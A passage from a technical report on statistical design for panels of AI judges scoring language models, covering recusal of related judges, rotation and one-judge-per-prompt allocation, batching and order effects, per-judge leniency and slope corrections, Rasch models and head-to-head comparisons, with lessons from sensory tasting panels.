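Sometimes the cheaper option is to let an existing judge fill one more cell, for example after a pilot has found no sign of bias. Tjur gives a formula for the benefit. Send one ampere from contestant $i$ to contestant $k$, and let $u_j$ and $u_c$ be the voltages at the judge and the contestant in the empty cell. Filling that cell reduces $R_{ik}$ by

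$$\frac{(u_c - u_j)^2}{1 + R_{jc}}$$

The reduction can't be negative, so under the additive model an extra score never makes a comparison less precise, provided it is as reliable as the others. In the three-model chain, letting judge A score contestant B would cut the variance of the comparison between B and C by $16\sigma^2/6 \approx 2.67\sigma^2$. When nobody knows whether a judge and a contestant are related, designers can calculate how much precision they would lose by leaving that cell empty, and recuse the judge as a precaution if the loss is small.

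## How should scoring work be divided among the eligible judges?

Having every eligible judge score every answer often costs too much, so designers have to choose which judge scores which answers. If no judge recuses, an even rotation works well. If some do, it is better to assign each prompt to one judge and have it score every contestant it is eligible to judge, because rotation alone would not make the contestants' averages any fairer.

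### Rotating the judges on a complete panel

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways to allocate a fixed number of judge calls, with a single judge as the baseline. Suppose a panel has $K$ judges and $n$ prompts, and each contestant gets $B$ judge calls per prompt. Let $\sigma_a^2$ be the variance between a contestant's repeated answers to the same prompt, $\sigma_\ell^2$ the variance of leniency across the panel, and $\sigma_e^2$ the variance of the remaining noise. The variances below leave out the effect of prompt choice because it is the same for every allocation.

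| Allocation | Variance of a contestant's score | Winner differs from the full panel's, 5 calls per prompt | Same, 50 calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One randomly drawn judge scores everything | $\sigma_\ell^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}{nB}$ | 51% | about 50% |
| A randomly drawn judge scores each answer | $\dfrac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_\ell^2+\sigma_e^2}{nB}$ | 33% | 6.7% |
| Every judge scores each answer | $\dfrac{K\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}{nB}$ | 27% | 2.5% |
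| Judges take turns, one per answer | $\dfrac{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_e^2}{nB}$ | 20% | 0.2% |

The percentages come from 5,000 random subsamples of the MT-Bench scores. With a single judge, a larger budget never shrinks the leniency term. Drawing a new judge for each answer turns leniency into noise that averages out slowly. Having every judge score each answer cancels leniency exactly, but five calls then cover one answer instead of five. Rotation, which Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge, also cancels leniency, and each call covers a new answer. For GPT-5.2 at five calls per prompt, the variance is about 0.0024 under both other multi-judge methods and 0.0016 under rotation.

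The 20% is less serious than it sounds, because Gemini led GPT by only 0.03 points in the full data and swapping them is hardly an error. On MindEval, where the winner led by half a point, none of the three multi-judge allocations changed the winner at five calls per prompt, while a single judge changed it in 20% of runs.

Rotation works even with one call per prompt, because the cycle can continue from one prompt to the next. Differences in the judges' leniency then cancel over the whole benchmark, provided every judge scores the same number of prompts. Zhu and colleagues shuffle the prompts first so that the cycle can't line up with the order of topics.

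They also show that, for a fixed number of answers, the variance is lowest when every answer is to a different prompt. Scoring the same answer repeatedly is also a poor use of money. In the simulated data of *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, one judge with one wording of the rubric had a reliability of 0.74. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two judges and two wordings raised it to 0.88.

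### Why rotation fails after recusals

Leniency cancels in a rotation only if every judge scores every contestant equally often. If contestant $i$'s own judge recuses, rotating through the others leaves an average leniency of $-\ell_i/(K-1)$, the same error as averaging all their scores. On MT-Bench, rotation would require fewer scores but would still put Gemini about 0.26 points behind GPT.

An incomplete block analysis could correct this, since the rotation fills the same cells of the eligibility table. But two contestants may still face different judges on the same prompt. A judge may be generous on poetry and strict on code, and subtracting a single leniency figure for each judge doesn't remove that difference.

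### One judge per prompt

Both problems disappear from the comparison if the same judge scores every eligible contestant on a given prompt. Write $d_p$ for how easy prompt $p$ is and $h_{jp}$ for judge $j$'s extra generosity on it. The score is then

$$y_{jcp} = q_c + (\ell_j + d_p + h_{jp}) + g_{jc} + e_{jcp}$$

The part in brackets is the same for every contestant on that prompt, so subtracting one contestant's score from another's cancels it, and each prompt becomes its own small block.

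The best evidence for this arrangement comes from human raters. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems. They drew many smaller studies from the data and checked how often a second study's ranking kept every significant difference found by the first. For English–German, giving one rater all the systems' translations of a document roughly doubled that rate compared with unrestricted assignment. Giving each rater equally many translations from every system, but of different documents, which is close to what rotation does, was generally less effective.

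For a fixed number of ratings, Riley and colleagues also got more stable rankings by rating each translation once than by rating half as many documents twice. Giving raters equal workloads made rankings more stable for English–German but less stable for English–Chinese, where raters agreed less on single documents but more on the overall ranking. They still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) used the same grouping, with three annotators per document.

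### A worked example

Suppose four families, A to D, each enter two contestants and supply one judge, and a fifth judge is neutral. There are 600 prompts, and each judge gets 120 of them at random. Each family judge scores the six contestants from other families on its prompts, which takes 720 calls. The neutral judge scores all eight, which takes 960. The total is 4 × 720 + 960 = 3,840 calls. Having every eligible judge score every answer would take 19,200.

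Each contestant is scored on 480 prompts, all except the 120 assigned to its own family's judge, which it doesn't need to answer. Two contestants from different families are both scored on the 360 prompts assigned to the other three judges, and two from the same family are both scored on the same 480.

Plain averages over the 480 prompts would still be unfair. If judge A were as lenient as Gemini on MT-Bench (+0.77) and judge B as strict as GPT (−0.66), A's contestants would lose (0.77 + 0.66)/4 = 0.36 points relative to B's.

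The simplest fair comparison averages the difference between two contestants' scores over their 360 shared prompts. However, each pair of families shares a different set of prompts, so A's lead over B plus B's lead over C may not equal A's lead over C. A regression with one term for each contestant and one for each prompt produces a single consistent set of scores. It also uses indirect comparisons, so if noise is the only source of error, it estimates the gap between families as precisely as a direct comparison on 459 shared prompts would.

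With judge-by-contestant interaction included, the variance of that gap is

$$0.523\left(\sigma_g^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{120}\right)$$

where 0.523 is the electrical resistance between the two contestants in the eligibility table. Take $\sigma_g^2$ = 0.225, as estimated from the MT-Bench table, and noise of 1.5 points on a single prompt. The standard error is then 0.36 for a claim about judges of this general kind. Paying for all 19,200 calls would lower it to 0.35 at best. For a claim about these five judges only, it would fall from 0.19 to no less than 0.17. The additional calls achieve so little because they don't reduce the interaction.

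Adding judges would help more. With five extra neutral judges and 60 prompts for each of the ten, the panel would need 4,320 calls, and the standard error for the general claim would fall to 0.24. This error estimate assumes the new judges' preferences are independent of the existing judges', which is optimistic given how much Kohli's nine judges overlapped.

If only one judge scores each prompt, designers can't directly measure how much judges disagree about the same answer. To measure this, they can have every eligible judge score a small random subset of prompts. In this example, 30 such prompts would add 768 calls.

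### What tasting panels do when nobody can taste everything

A long list of contestants can make even one judge per prompt too expensive. Tasting panels have the same problem when there are more samples than an assessor can rate reliably in one session, which is when ISO's *Sensory analysis — Methodology — Balanced incomplete block designs* (ISO 29842, 2024) applies. In its example, ten assessors each taste three of five samples. Each sample gets six ratings, so the means are equally precise, and three assessors taste both samples in any pair, so the comparisons are equally sensitive.

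Under the standard, analysts repeat the whole design until the results are precise enough. If a panel normally collects twelve ratings per sample and one round of the design supplies three, the panel runs four rounds. Each assessor tastes the samples in random order. Analysts must also check that their software can handle incomplete blocks, because many standard analysis-of-variance routines can't.

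ISO limits how much each assessor tastes, but asks that each taste as many samples as possible within that limit. An assessor who tastes only part of the range of samples may exaggerate the differences within that part. This supports letting an AI judge score every eligible contestant on a prompt if it reads their answers together. Recusal also narrows the range a judge sees, especially when the judge's own model family includes the strongest or weakest contestants.

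Balanced designs often need an awkward number of assessors. *Trends and Directions of Preference Elicitation and Assessment in Food Science* (Sipos, Galambosi and colleagues, 2025) lists the designs in the standard. With samples in groups of three, seven samples need only seven assessors, but eight need 56.

### Near-balanced designs for irregular panels

*Near-Balanced Incomplete Block Designs with An Application to Poster Competitions* (Niu and Rosenberger, 2018) addresses a university contest where a balanced design was impractical. There were about 200 posters and 100 judges, and each judge scored five posters. A balanced design for 201 posters would have needed 50 reviews per poster and 2,010 judges. The organizers also didn't know how many judges would turn up until the day of the contest.

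Niu and Rosenberger's algorithm makes one judge's list at a time. Each new list includes one poster from an earlier list, which keeps the design connected. The algorithm draws the other four at random from the posters with the fewest reviews so far. Every list after the first can add four new posters, so 50 lists are enough to cover and connect all 200. The organizers hand out the lists in order, so the design stays connected however many judges arrive. A stricter version also ensures that no two judges share more than one poster.

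Niu and Rosenberger simulated 1,000 contests with 30 awards each to compare their near-balanced designs with random assignment. Random assignment gave every poster at least one review, but 27 of its 1,000 assignments were disconnected. Near-balanced assignment gave about one more award per contest to a deserving poster than random assignment did. Under every design, typically only 18 of the 30 best posters won, mainly because posters averaged 2.5 reviews each. Niu and Rosenberger recommend the simpler version of their design, which picked winners at least as well as the stricter one.

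The analysis treats leniency as random, partly because this still produces scores if an administrative mistake disconnects the design. That choice is safer with 100 randomly assigned judges than with a small AI panel that has recusals.

An AI panel can use the same algorithm with prompts in place of the poster judges. Each prompt gets one AI judge, and the algorithm picks that prompt's contestants only from those the judge may score. With hundreds of prompts, the assignment is unlikely to become disconnected by chance, so the main danger is an eligibility table that was already disconnected.

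### Scoring answers together or separately

In the worked example, judges score one answer per call. Putting all the answers to a prompt in a single call would reduce the number of calls from 3,840 to 600, but a judge's verdict on one answer could then depend on the others.

Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, measured this dependence in Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They showed each model a batch of 30 research proposals 200 times, shuffled each time, and had it accept or reject the proposals one after another. Gemini accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Li and Ding described the judges with a logistic model. In its simplest form, the log-odds of accepting proposal $v$ in batch $t$ are

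$$\theta_v + \beta\,y_{\text{prev}} + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{first}} + u_t$$

Here $\theta_v$ is the proposal's quality, $y_{\text{prev}}$ is 1 if the judge has just accepted a proposal, $\gamma$ applies only to the first proposal, and $u_t$ is the judge's generosity in that batch. The estimate of $\beta$ was negative for all three judges. In a batch of six equally good proposals, Claude's fitted coefficients imply a 91% chance of acceptance for the first and 42% for the second. For Gemini, the chances vary only between 66% and 70%.

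A Williams square balances these effects. For four answers, the orders are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each answer appears once in every position and comes immediately after each of the others exactly once. Such a square exists for any even number of answers. In the worked example, a family judge would read six answers at a time and use each of its six orders 20 times over 120 prompts. The neutral judge would read eight and use each of its eight orders 15 times. According to Sipos and colleagues, the tasting standard's appendix includes incomplete designs balanced in the same two ways.

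The square has only a small advantage over random order. Li and Ding simulated the search for the best of six items, using 6 to 18 batches. With Claude's coefficients, the right item was picked 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points more often with the square than with random orders. With Gemini's coefficients, there was no detectable difference. The square also had no clear benefit when the analysis already modeled order effects. Random order is therefore usually good enough for picking a winner.

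Comparing groups of items can go wrong even with perfect shuffling. Li and Ding simulated two groups with the same average quality on the log-odds scale, one much more varied than the other. With 150 batches, the more varied group had the higher acceptance rate in 98.1% of runs. A contestant's answers to many prompts also form a group, so the same problem can affect model rankings based on yes-or-no verdicts if those rankings are meant to reflect average quality on the log-odds scale. If they are meant to reflect acceptance rates, there is no error, because the more varied group did do better.

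A judge's decision on an item can depend on which other items share the prompt, and neither shuffling nor Williams squares removes that effect. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, gave five open-weight models the same 2,000 items per task in random batches of 25. When they drew new batches, 11% to 22% of decisions changed on detecting harmful comments and grading short answers. Overall accuracy barely moved, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. More than half of the changes remained after taking a majority vote over nine orders of each batch. For somewhat larger models, 6% to 15% of decisions changed, so the best current judges may be less affected. On star ratings, an easy task, only 2.9% to 3.9% of the original five models' decisions changed.

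Xie and Alanwar recommend scoring ambiguous items one per call and caching the shared instructions, which recovers most of the extra cost. This is sensible for a judging panel unless a pilot shows that batching doesn't change the scores. Judges that compare two answers have to see both, so each comparison needs to run in both orders, as in Awuni and colleagues' study.

### Judges with different prices

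Equal shares are efficient only if judges cost about the same, and Zhu and colleagues leave the case of unequal prices open. If each judge should still count equally in the final score, the cheapest way to reach a given precision is roughly to assign prompts in proportion to $\sigma_j/\sqrt{c_j}$, where $c_j$ is judge $j$'s cost per call and $\sigma_j$ is the noise in its scores. A judge that costs four times as much as an equally noisy one then gets half as many prompts. The analysis should average scores within each judge before combining judges, or the cheaper judges' preferences will count for more.

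Other methods adjust the allocation as scores come in. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) uses more queries on answers whose scores vary more. Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend this to several judges with known prices and unknown noise, and weight each score by the inverse of its variance. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, use a small labeled set to find judges that add nothing new and specialists that help only on certain kinds of examples.

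These methods can save money, but they were not designed to keep comparisons fair after recusals. The first two account for how noisy each judge is but not how lenient, so they could send one contestant's answers mostly to a cheap, lenient judge. Designers can avoid this by using a pilot to set each judge's share and then fixing the shares for the main run. If they adapt during the run, they should choose one judge for each prompt, so that the same judge scores every eligible contestant's answer.

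### A procedure

1. Fill in the eligibility table, and treat doubtful pairings as recusals if the loss of precision is small.
2. Check that the table is connected, and that it stays connected if any one judge drops out. The worked example passes even without its neutral judge.
3. Decide how many prompts each judge will get, and calculate the variance of the comparisons that matter most.
4. Sort the prompts by topic and assign judges at random within each topic. With six topics of 100 prompts, each of the five judges gets 20 prompts per topic.
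5. Simulate the whole panel with plausible leniencies and run the planned analysis on the invented scores.
6. Fix the analysis plan before collecting any real scores.

Giving each judge a mix of topics matters more when judges recuse, because if judge D happened to get all the coding prompts, family D's contestants would have no coding scores.

A simulation needs realistic differences between judges, which can be large, as on MT-Bench. *LLM Judges as Raters* found a spread between judges of 15% to 33% of the score range on English school essays, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), switching judge models shifted leniency by up to 56.1 percentage points when judges marked answers right or wrong, even though the judges' average accuracy was 96.5%.

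Each simulated run starts from known qualities, so designers can count how often the planned analysis finds the true winner and how often its error bars contain the true gap. In the worked example, suppose one of A's contestants is truly 0.3 points better than one of B's, and their judges have the leniencies of Gemini and GPT. Unadjusted scores would put A's contestant 0.06 points behind on average. With the fixed-panel standard error of 0.19, the adjusted scores would put it ahead about 94% of the time.

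The analysis plan should settle early which regression to use and how to handle unreadable outputs, late conflicts and judges that drop out. *LLM Judges as Raters*, for example, fixed its plan before collecting data. Partway through the study, a provider withdrew one judge, which had scored the Portuguese essays but not the English ones. The plan did not allow a substitute, so the study kept that judge's Portuguese scores and ran the English part without it.

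A judge can also change while it remains available. All five version changes in that study shifted severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts. Panels should keep each judge on the same version where the provider allows it and regularly rescore a small set of answers. They should also score all the contestants on one prompt before starting the next. If a judge becomes stricter halfway through, the change affects all the contestants equally on the later prompts and cancels out. If the judge scored one contestant at a time, the contestants it scored last would look worse than they are.

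## What if judges differ by more than a constant?

The additive analysis gives each judge a single leniency figure, so a judge that is half a point generous to one contestant should be half a point generous to all of them. The MT-Bench self-scores from Zhu and colleagues can test that assumption. The earlier fit to the other twenty cells predicted self-scores for Gemini and GPT, and it also predicts them for the remaining three models. Any large gap between a predicted and an actual self-score comes from either own-family bias or a fault in the additive model.

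### Predicting the diagonal

| Judge | Scores for the other four models | Score for itself | Additive prediction | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.87 to 8.02 | 8.02 | 6.33 | +1.69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.09 to 8.20 | 8.67 | 7.87 | +0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.16 to 9.71 | 9.88 | 9.52 | +0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.99 to 8.68 | 8.52 | 8.19 | +0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.39 to 9.06 | 8.71 | 8.48 | +0.23 |

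Qwen appears to be by far the most biased judge, possibly because it shrinks real differences between answers. Its predicted score for its own answers is 6.33, which is the grand mean of 8.08 minus 1.29 because the other judges scored Qwen's answers far below the rest, and minus another 0.46 because the Qwen judge is slightly strict. That is unlike any score this judge gave. It put Llama only 0.15 points below Gemini, although their adjusted scores are 0.86 apart. A judge that shrinks differences this much might well have given answers like Qwen's nearly 8 points whoever wrote them.

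To allow for this, we can give each judge a slope $b_j$ as well as an offset $a_j$:

$$y_{jc} = a_j + b_j\,q_c + \text{error}$$

A judge's slope is how many points its score rises when a contestant's quality rises by one point. The additive model sets every slope to 1. Calculating the slopes from the same twenty cells instead changes the predictions a lot.

| Judge | Slope | Prediction with slope | Excess |
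|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.1 | 7.76 | +0.26 |
| GPT | 1.1 | 7.95 | +0.72 |
| Gemini | 1.4 | 9.99 | −0.11 |
| Claude | 1.4 | 8.39 | +0.13 |
| Llama | 0.3 | 8.67 | +0.04 |

The slopes remove most of Qwen's excess but leave most of GPT's. They also remove 97% of the squared error that the additive model left in the twenty cells. The typical remaining error is about 0.06 points, no more than the choice of 80 questions could produce. So on this panel, the judges' apparent preferences for particular contestants in the additive analysis came almost entirely from differences in how widely they spread their scores. GPT's 0.72 is many times larger than the remaining errors and looks like real own-family bias.

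Qwen's 0.26 is much less certain. Apart from its own model, the weakest contestant the Qwen judge scored was Llama, and Qwen's answers were about 0.9 points weaker than Llama's. A judge that barely separates good answers might still mark bad ones down sharply, and no score in the Qwen judge's row shows whether it would. Flat scoring is a good explanation of the excess, but the table doesn't rule out favoritism.

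The result is similar in MindEval, but with a different biased judge. The additive excesses are 1.17 points for Claude and 0.91 for Qwen, on a scale of 1 to 5. When each judge has its own slope, Claude's excess is still about 1.0, but Qwen's is about −0.3. Claude scored itself above the panel's average for it and the other four contestants below theirs.

The ranking depends on the value that the analysis puts in the empty cell, because each cell makes up one-fifth of a contestant's score. With slopes, Qwen's adjusted score on MT-Bench rises from 6.79 to 7.08 and Gemini's from 8.68 to 8.77. Gemini's lead grows from 0.12 to about 0.19, and GPT and Claude remain practically tied. The additive analysis gives too low a score to a strong contestant whose own judge spreads its scores widely, and to a weak one whose own judge's scores vary little. It gives too high a score to a strong contestant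 whose own judge's scores vary little, which could matter more because that contestant may be competing for first place.

### Scale use in AI judges

Psychometricians distinguish two habits that narrow a rater's scores. According to *Two methods for the practical analysis of rating data* (2003), a rater with central tendency rarely uses the ends of the scale, while one with restriction of range keeps to a narrow band that can lie anywhere. The Qwen judge shows restriction of range because it scores everything near 8 out of 10.

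*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several findings that AI evaluators avoid extreme ratings. AI judges can also bunch their scores at the generous end. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges did this when they had no reference answer, since most answers look good in isolation. They scored pairs of answers from a preference dataset, in which one answer had been chosen over the other. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the chosen answer a higher score only 50.1% of the time, and InternLM2.5 20B only 16.9%. Many of the other pairs were ties that a finer scale might have separated.

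How a judge uses the scale can also depend on the task. *LLM Judges as Raters*, the essay-marking audit, found that its judges scored the weakest fifth of Portuguese essays 62 points out of 1,000 above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of that pattern is a statistical artifact, because an unusually high human mark often reflects some luck and any second mark will tend to be lower. The audit avoided this problem on four sets of English essays, each marked by two trained raters, by sorting the essays by one rater's marks and comparing the judges with the other's. All eleven judges still compressed the scale on two of the sets. They did not compress it on the third, and on the fourth they generally spread the essays more widely than the human rater did. Designers therefore shouldn't apply a slope estimated on one task to another.

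### What tasting panels do about it

Tasting panels try to prevent these differences before correcting for them. Sipos and colleagues list one international standard for selecting and training assessors (ISO 8586) and another for monitoring them (ISO 11132). Training often uses reference samples to fix what each score means. In *Predicting thickness perception of liquid food products from their non-Newtonian rheology*, a trained panel of 11 to 14 people scored soups and similar products from 0 to 15 after learning to match intensities to a series of salt solutions. This let the researchers compare the intensities of different attributes on one scale.

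Trained people still keep some of their scoring habits. *Using Multiple Sensory Profiling Methods to Gain Insight into Temporal Perceptions* reports significant interactions between panelist and product on all 15 attributes of a set of pea-protein drinks, and notes that extensive training rarely prevents them. Panel leaders therefore routinely check scale use. *The MAM-CAP table* adds scale use to the three usual measures of an assessor's performance (repeatability, discrimination between products and agreement with the panel).

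One simple correction is to standardize each assessor's scores, as *Flavor Profiling Using Comprehensive Mass Spectrometry Analysis of Metabolites in Tomato Soups* does. It subtracts the assessor's mean and divides by the assessor's standard deviation:

$$\tilde y_{jc} = \frac{y_{jc} - \bar y_j}{s_j}$$

Standardizing each judge's scores would work badly on a recusing panel, because the standard deviation, like the mean, depends on which contestants a judge scored. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies noise. On MT-Bench, the Qwen judge's scores for other models span 0.15 points and the Gemini judge's span 2.55. After standardizing, those ranges become 2.3 and 2.1 standard deviations, so the Qwen judge would have slightly more influence than the Gemini judge, even though it hardly separated the contestants.

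The usual model-based correction comes from Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015), in *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*. Their mixed assessor model estimates a slope for each assessor. In this report's symbols, with $r$ for a repeated tasting, the version in Kuznetsova and Brockhoff (2016), in *Tutorial for the SensMixed application*, is

$$y_{jcr} = \mu + \ell_j + q_c + \beta_j x_c + d_{jc} + e_{jcr}$$

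Here $x_c$ is the product's average score minus the grand mean, and $\beta_j$ measures how much more or less assessor $j$ spreads the products than the panel does. The $\beta$s sum to zero, so the full slope $1+\beta_j$ averages 1. For the Qwen judge, $\beta_j$ would be about −0.9. The term $d_{jc}$ is the disagreement that remains after accounting for differences in scale use, and is the part that reflects taste.

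Brockhoff and colleagues applied the model to 8,619 attributes from 369 tasting studies and found significant differences in slope for 45.3% of them. The model detected a significant difference between products for 66.1% of attributes, compared with 60.3% for the standard analysis, because it didn't count differences in slope as error. Its confidence intervals were wider than those of the standard analysis more often than they were narrower, so the extra detections didn't come from assuming less uncertainty.

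In *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis*, Smilde and Næs (2023) showed that the model can still overstate the significance of product differences when some assessors are less reproducible than others. They recommend running the same analysis on data with no real differences, made for example by shuffling the scores, and comparing the results. AI judges also vary in reproducibility, and an analyst can run this check without more judge calls.

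Slopes can also help diagnose a judge. *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model* splits an assessor's slope into a general scoring habit and a sensitivity to one attribute. The Qwen judge has a slope of roughly 0.1 on MT-Bench and 0.2 on MindEval, which suggests a general habit or a general inability to tell good answers from bad. The Llama judge's slope rises from 0.3 on MT-Bench to about 0.7 on MindEval, so its flat scoring on MT-Bench probably has more to do with that task.

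### How many contestants a slope needs

A slope needs at least three contestants that differ in quality. A line can always be drawn exactly through two points, so two contestants provide no way to check whether the line is right. Kuznetsova and Brockhoff's test of an individual slope has $J-2$ degrees of freedom for $J$ products, and their software requires at least three products.

That software also requires every assessor to score every product, which rules out a recusing panel. The covariate $x_c$ is another problem because it is based on the plain average, which on a recusing panel contains the unfairness that the correction is meant to remove. The remedy is to multiply each judge's slope by the contestant's quality itself instead of by $x_c$. *The mixed assessor model and the multiplicative mixed model* describes the mixed assessor model as a linear approximation of this fuller model.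 An analyst can start from the additive scores, fit each judge's line, re-estimate the contestants' qualities from those lines, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. The MT-Bench slopes above come from this procedure.

On a recusing panel, those qualities are unknown too. If $K$ models judge one another but not themselves, there are $K(K-1)$ scores from which to estimate $K$ offsets, $K$ slopes and $K$ qualities. That makes $3K-2$ free parameters, because the zero point and the unit of quality are arbitrary.

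| Models, $K$ | Scores | Quantities to estimate | Left for checking the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 7 | none, and no unique answer |
| 4 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 5 | 20 | 13 | 7 |
| 8 | 56 | 22 | 34 |
| 12 | 132 | 34 | 98 |

Five models are therefore about the fewest for which slopes are worth fitting without outside help. The spread in the contestants' quality matters as much as their number. If the error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$ and the qualities $q_c$ are known, a judge's estimated slope has variance $\sigma^2/\sum_c (q_c-\bar q)^2$, where the sum is over the contestants that judge scored. When the contestants are nearly equal in quality, even a large number of them provides almost no information about slopes. Differences in slope also do less damage then, because they multiply small differences in quality.

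Designers can supply the missing spread with reference answers, which serve the same purpose as the salt solutions. Every judge would score a few sets of answers from unrelated models, including a deliberately poor set and a very good one. Answers from an unrelated model as weak as Qwen would have shown whether the Qwen judge marks bad answers down.

*LLM Judges as Raters* tried a similar remedy with essays that already had human marks. Without calibration, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting each judge's offset with 100 such essays reduced it to 160. Correcting the slope as well reduced it to 154, but that further improvement was within the noise. A more flexible method, which matched the whole distribution of scores, overfitted and left an error of 178. Most of the benefit on that task therefore came from correcting the offset. It is sensible to fit both the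 additive model and the model with slopes, and to treat any pair of contestants whose order differs between them as unresolved.

### Rasch models for ordered ratings

A linear model can predict scores outside the scale. The model with slopes predicts that the Gemini judge would give its own answers 9.99 out of 10. If Gemini had been slightly stronger, the predicted score would have exceeded 10. Whole-number marks are also a problem, because moving from 4 to 5 may be much harder than moving from 3 to 4.

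The many-facet Rasch model deals with both by predicting the probability of each mark. *A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* sets out an early version for human judges, and Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the model to AI raters. For contestant $c$, prompt $p$ and judge $j$,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{mark } k)}{P(\text{mark } k-1)} = \theta_c - \delta_p - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

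The contestant's ability is $\theta_c$, the prompt's difficulty is $\delta_p$ and the judge's severity is $\alpha_j$. The threshold $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of the step up to mark $k$. Everything is on a log-odds scale, so the same severity has less effect near the ends of the marking scale. If the only marks are pass and fail, a judge one unit stricter reduces a 50% chance of passing to 27%, but a 95% chance only to about 88%.

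This accounts for judges that run out of room at the top, but not for the Qwen judge, whose scores near 8 leave room in both directions. The basic Rasch model has one severity per judge and no slope, so it shares the additive model's main assumption. A version with separate thresholds for each judge can describe different uses of the scale, but it needs far more data, and some thresholds may be impossible to estimate. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) gives the example of a five-point scale on which one judge uses all five marks, so its scores determine four thresholds, while another uses only 3, 4 and 5, which determines two.

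The thresholds can show that a rating scale isn't working. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer ten questions about each of 5,990 social media comments from a hate speech dataset. For the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds came out in the wrong order, so some middle answers were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. Measuring agreement between the models would not have revealed the problem, because agreement was high even on violence (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The usual fix is to merge neighboring answers.

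A Rasch analysis also leaves a good deal unexplained. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the model to 17 small open-weight judges that rated 1,600 news summaries on four qualities, each from 1 to 5. Even after allowing for severity, the model predicted individual ratings with a root-mean-square error of 0.83 points. The AI judges were least predictable on factual consistency with the source, while human raters were least predictable on coherence. A single severity per judge can't capture these differences between qualities, so a panel that scores several qualities should examine each one separately.

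Rasch models assume some randomness in each rating, but AI judges often repeat themselves almost exactly. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* warns that such near-deterministic raters overfit. It recommends generalizability theory for planning how many judges and prompts to use, and Rasch analysis for flagging individual judges and adjusting their scores.

In simulations, the adjustment helps most when some models are judged far more often than others. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* simulated ranking 30 models from a mix of marks and pairwise verdicts. When comparisons were spread this unevenly, plain averages remained far from the true ranking even with the largest samples, while a statistical model that estimated the judges' biases came much closer. The simulated biases were the kinds the method was built to correct, so it may work less well on real panels.

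Despite the wide spread in severity, the pre-registered test in *LLM Judges as Raters* could not show that severity overturns rankings. This may seem to point the other way, but the test ranked the *judges* by how well they agreed with human marks. It estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and looked for pairs of judges that changed places. Sixteen of the 66 pairs did, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement measure, and only a reversal above 0.107 would have stood out from chance.

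That result does not cover rankings of *contestants*. Severity may matter little when choosing a judge, because a lenient judge can still agree with people about which essays are better. It matters for contestants when different judges score them, but in that audit the judges being compared had scored the same essays. The test was also too insensitive to rule out small effects on the ranking of judges.

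### Whether head-to-head comparison escapes the problem

Asking which of two answers is better avoids the rating scale. This removes the effect of leniency, and a judge that would give both answers an 8 still has to choose. According to Sipos and colleagues, ranking is less sensitive than other scales to habits such as avoiding extreme values, and paired comparison is good at detecting small differences. However, a choice doesn't show how large the difference is. A flat judge can also still be a problem, because a judge that can't tell two answers apart will pick each about half the time.

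Tastes don't cancel. *Accounting for Bias* writes the probability that judge $j$ prefers contestant A to contestant B as

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma + \lambda_{jA} - \lambda_{jB}\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\gamma$ is the advantage of being shown first, and $\lambda_{jA}$ is the judge's affinity for contestant A. For a GPT-4 judge on the original MT-Bench data, the estimated affinity for its own family was 0.411, enough to raise a model from that family from a 50% to a 60% chance of winning an otherwise even contest.

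That estimate deserves caution because it has no confidence interval, and verdicts from one judge can't separate that judge's affinity for a model family from the family's quality. The correction also raised the ability estimates of models from the judge's own provider. Removing favoritism alone should have lowered them, so the adjustments for position and length, or the confounding, must have had a larger effect.

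Recusal removes more judges in a head-to-head panel, because a judge must be eligible for both contestants. If $K$ families each supply one judge and one contestant, each pair keeps $K-2$ judges. Five families leave three judges per pair, and four leave two, who can split evenly. Three families leave only one judge per pair, and that judge is different for each pair.

Suppose contestants A, B and C have qualities of 7.2, 7.0 and 6.8. Each judge's bias raises its score for one of its two eligible contestants by 0.3 points and lowers its score for the other by 0.3, which adds 0.6 to the gap between them.

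| Pair | Only eligible judge | Gap in quality | Judge's taste | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C | A by 0.2 | 0.6 toward A | A by 0.8 |
| B and C | A | B by 0.2 | 0.6 toward B | B by 0.8 |
| A and C | B | A by 0.4 | 0.6 toward C | C by 0.2 |

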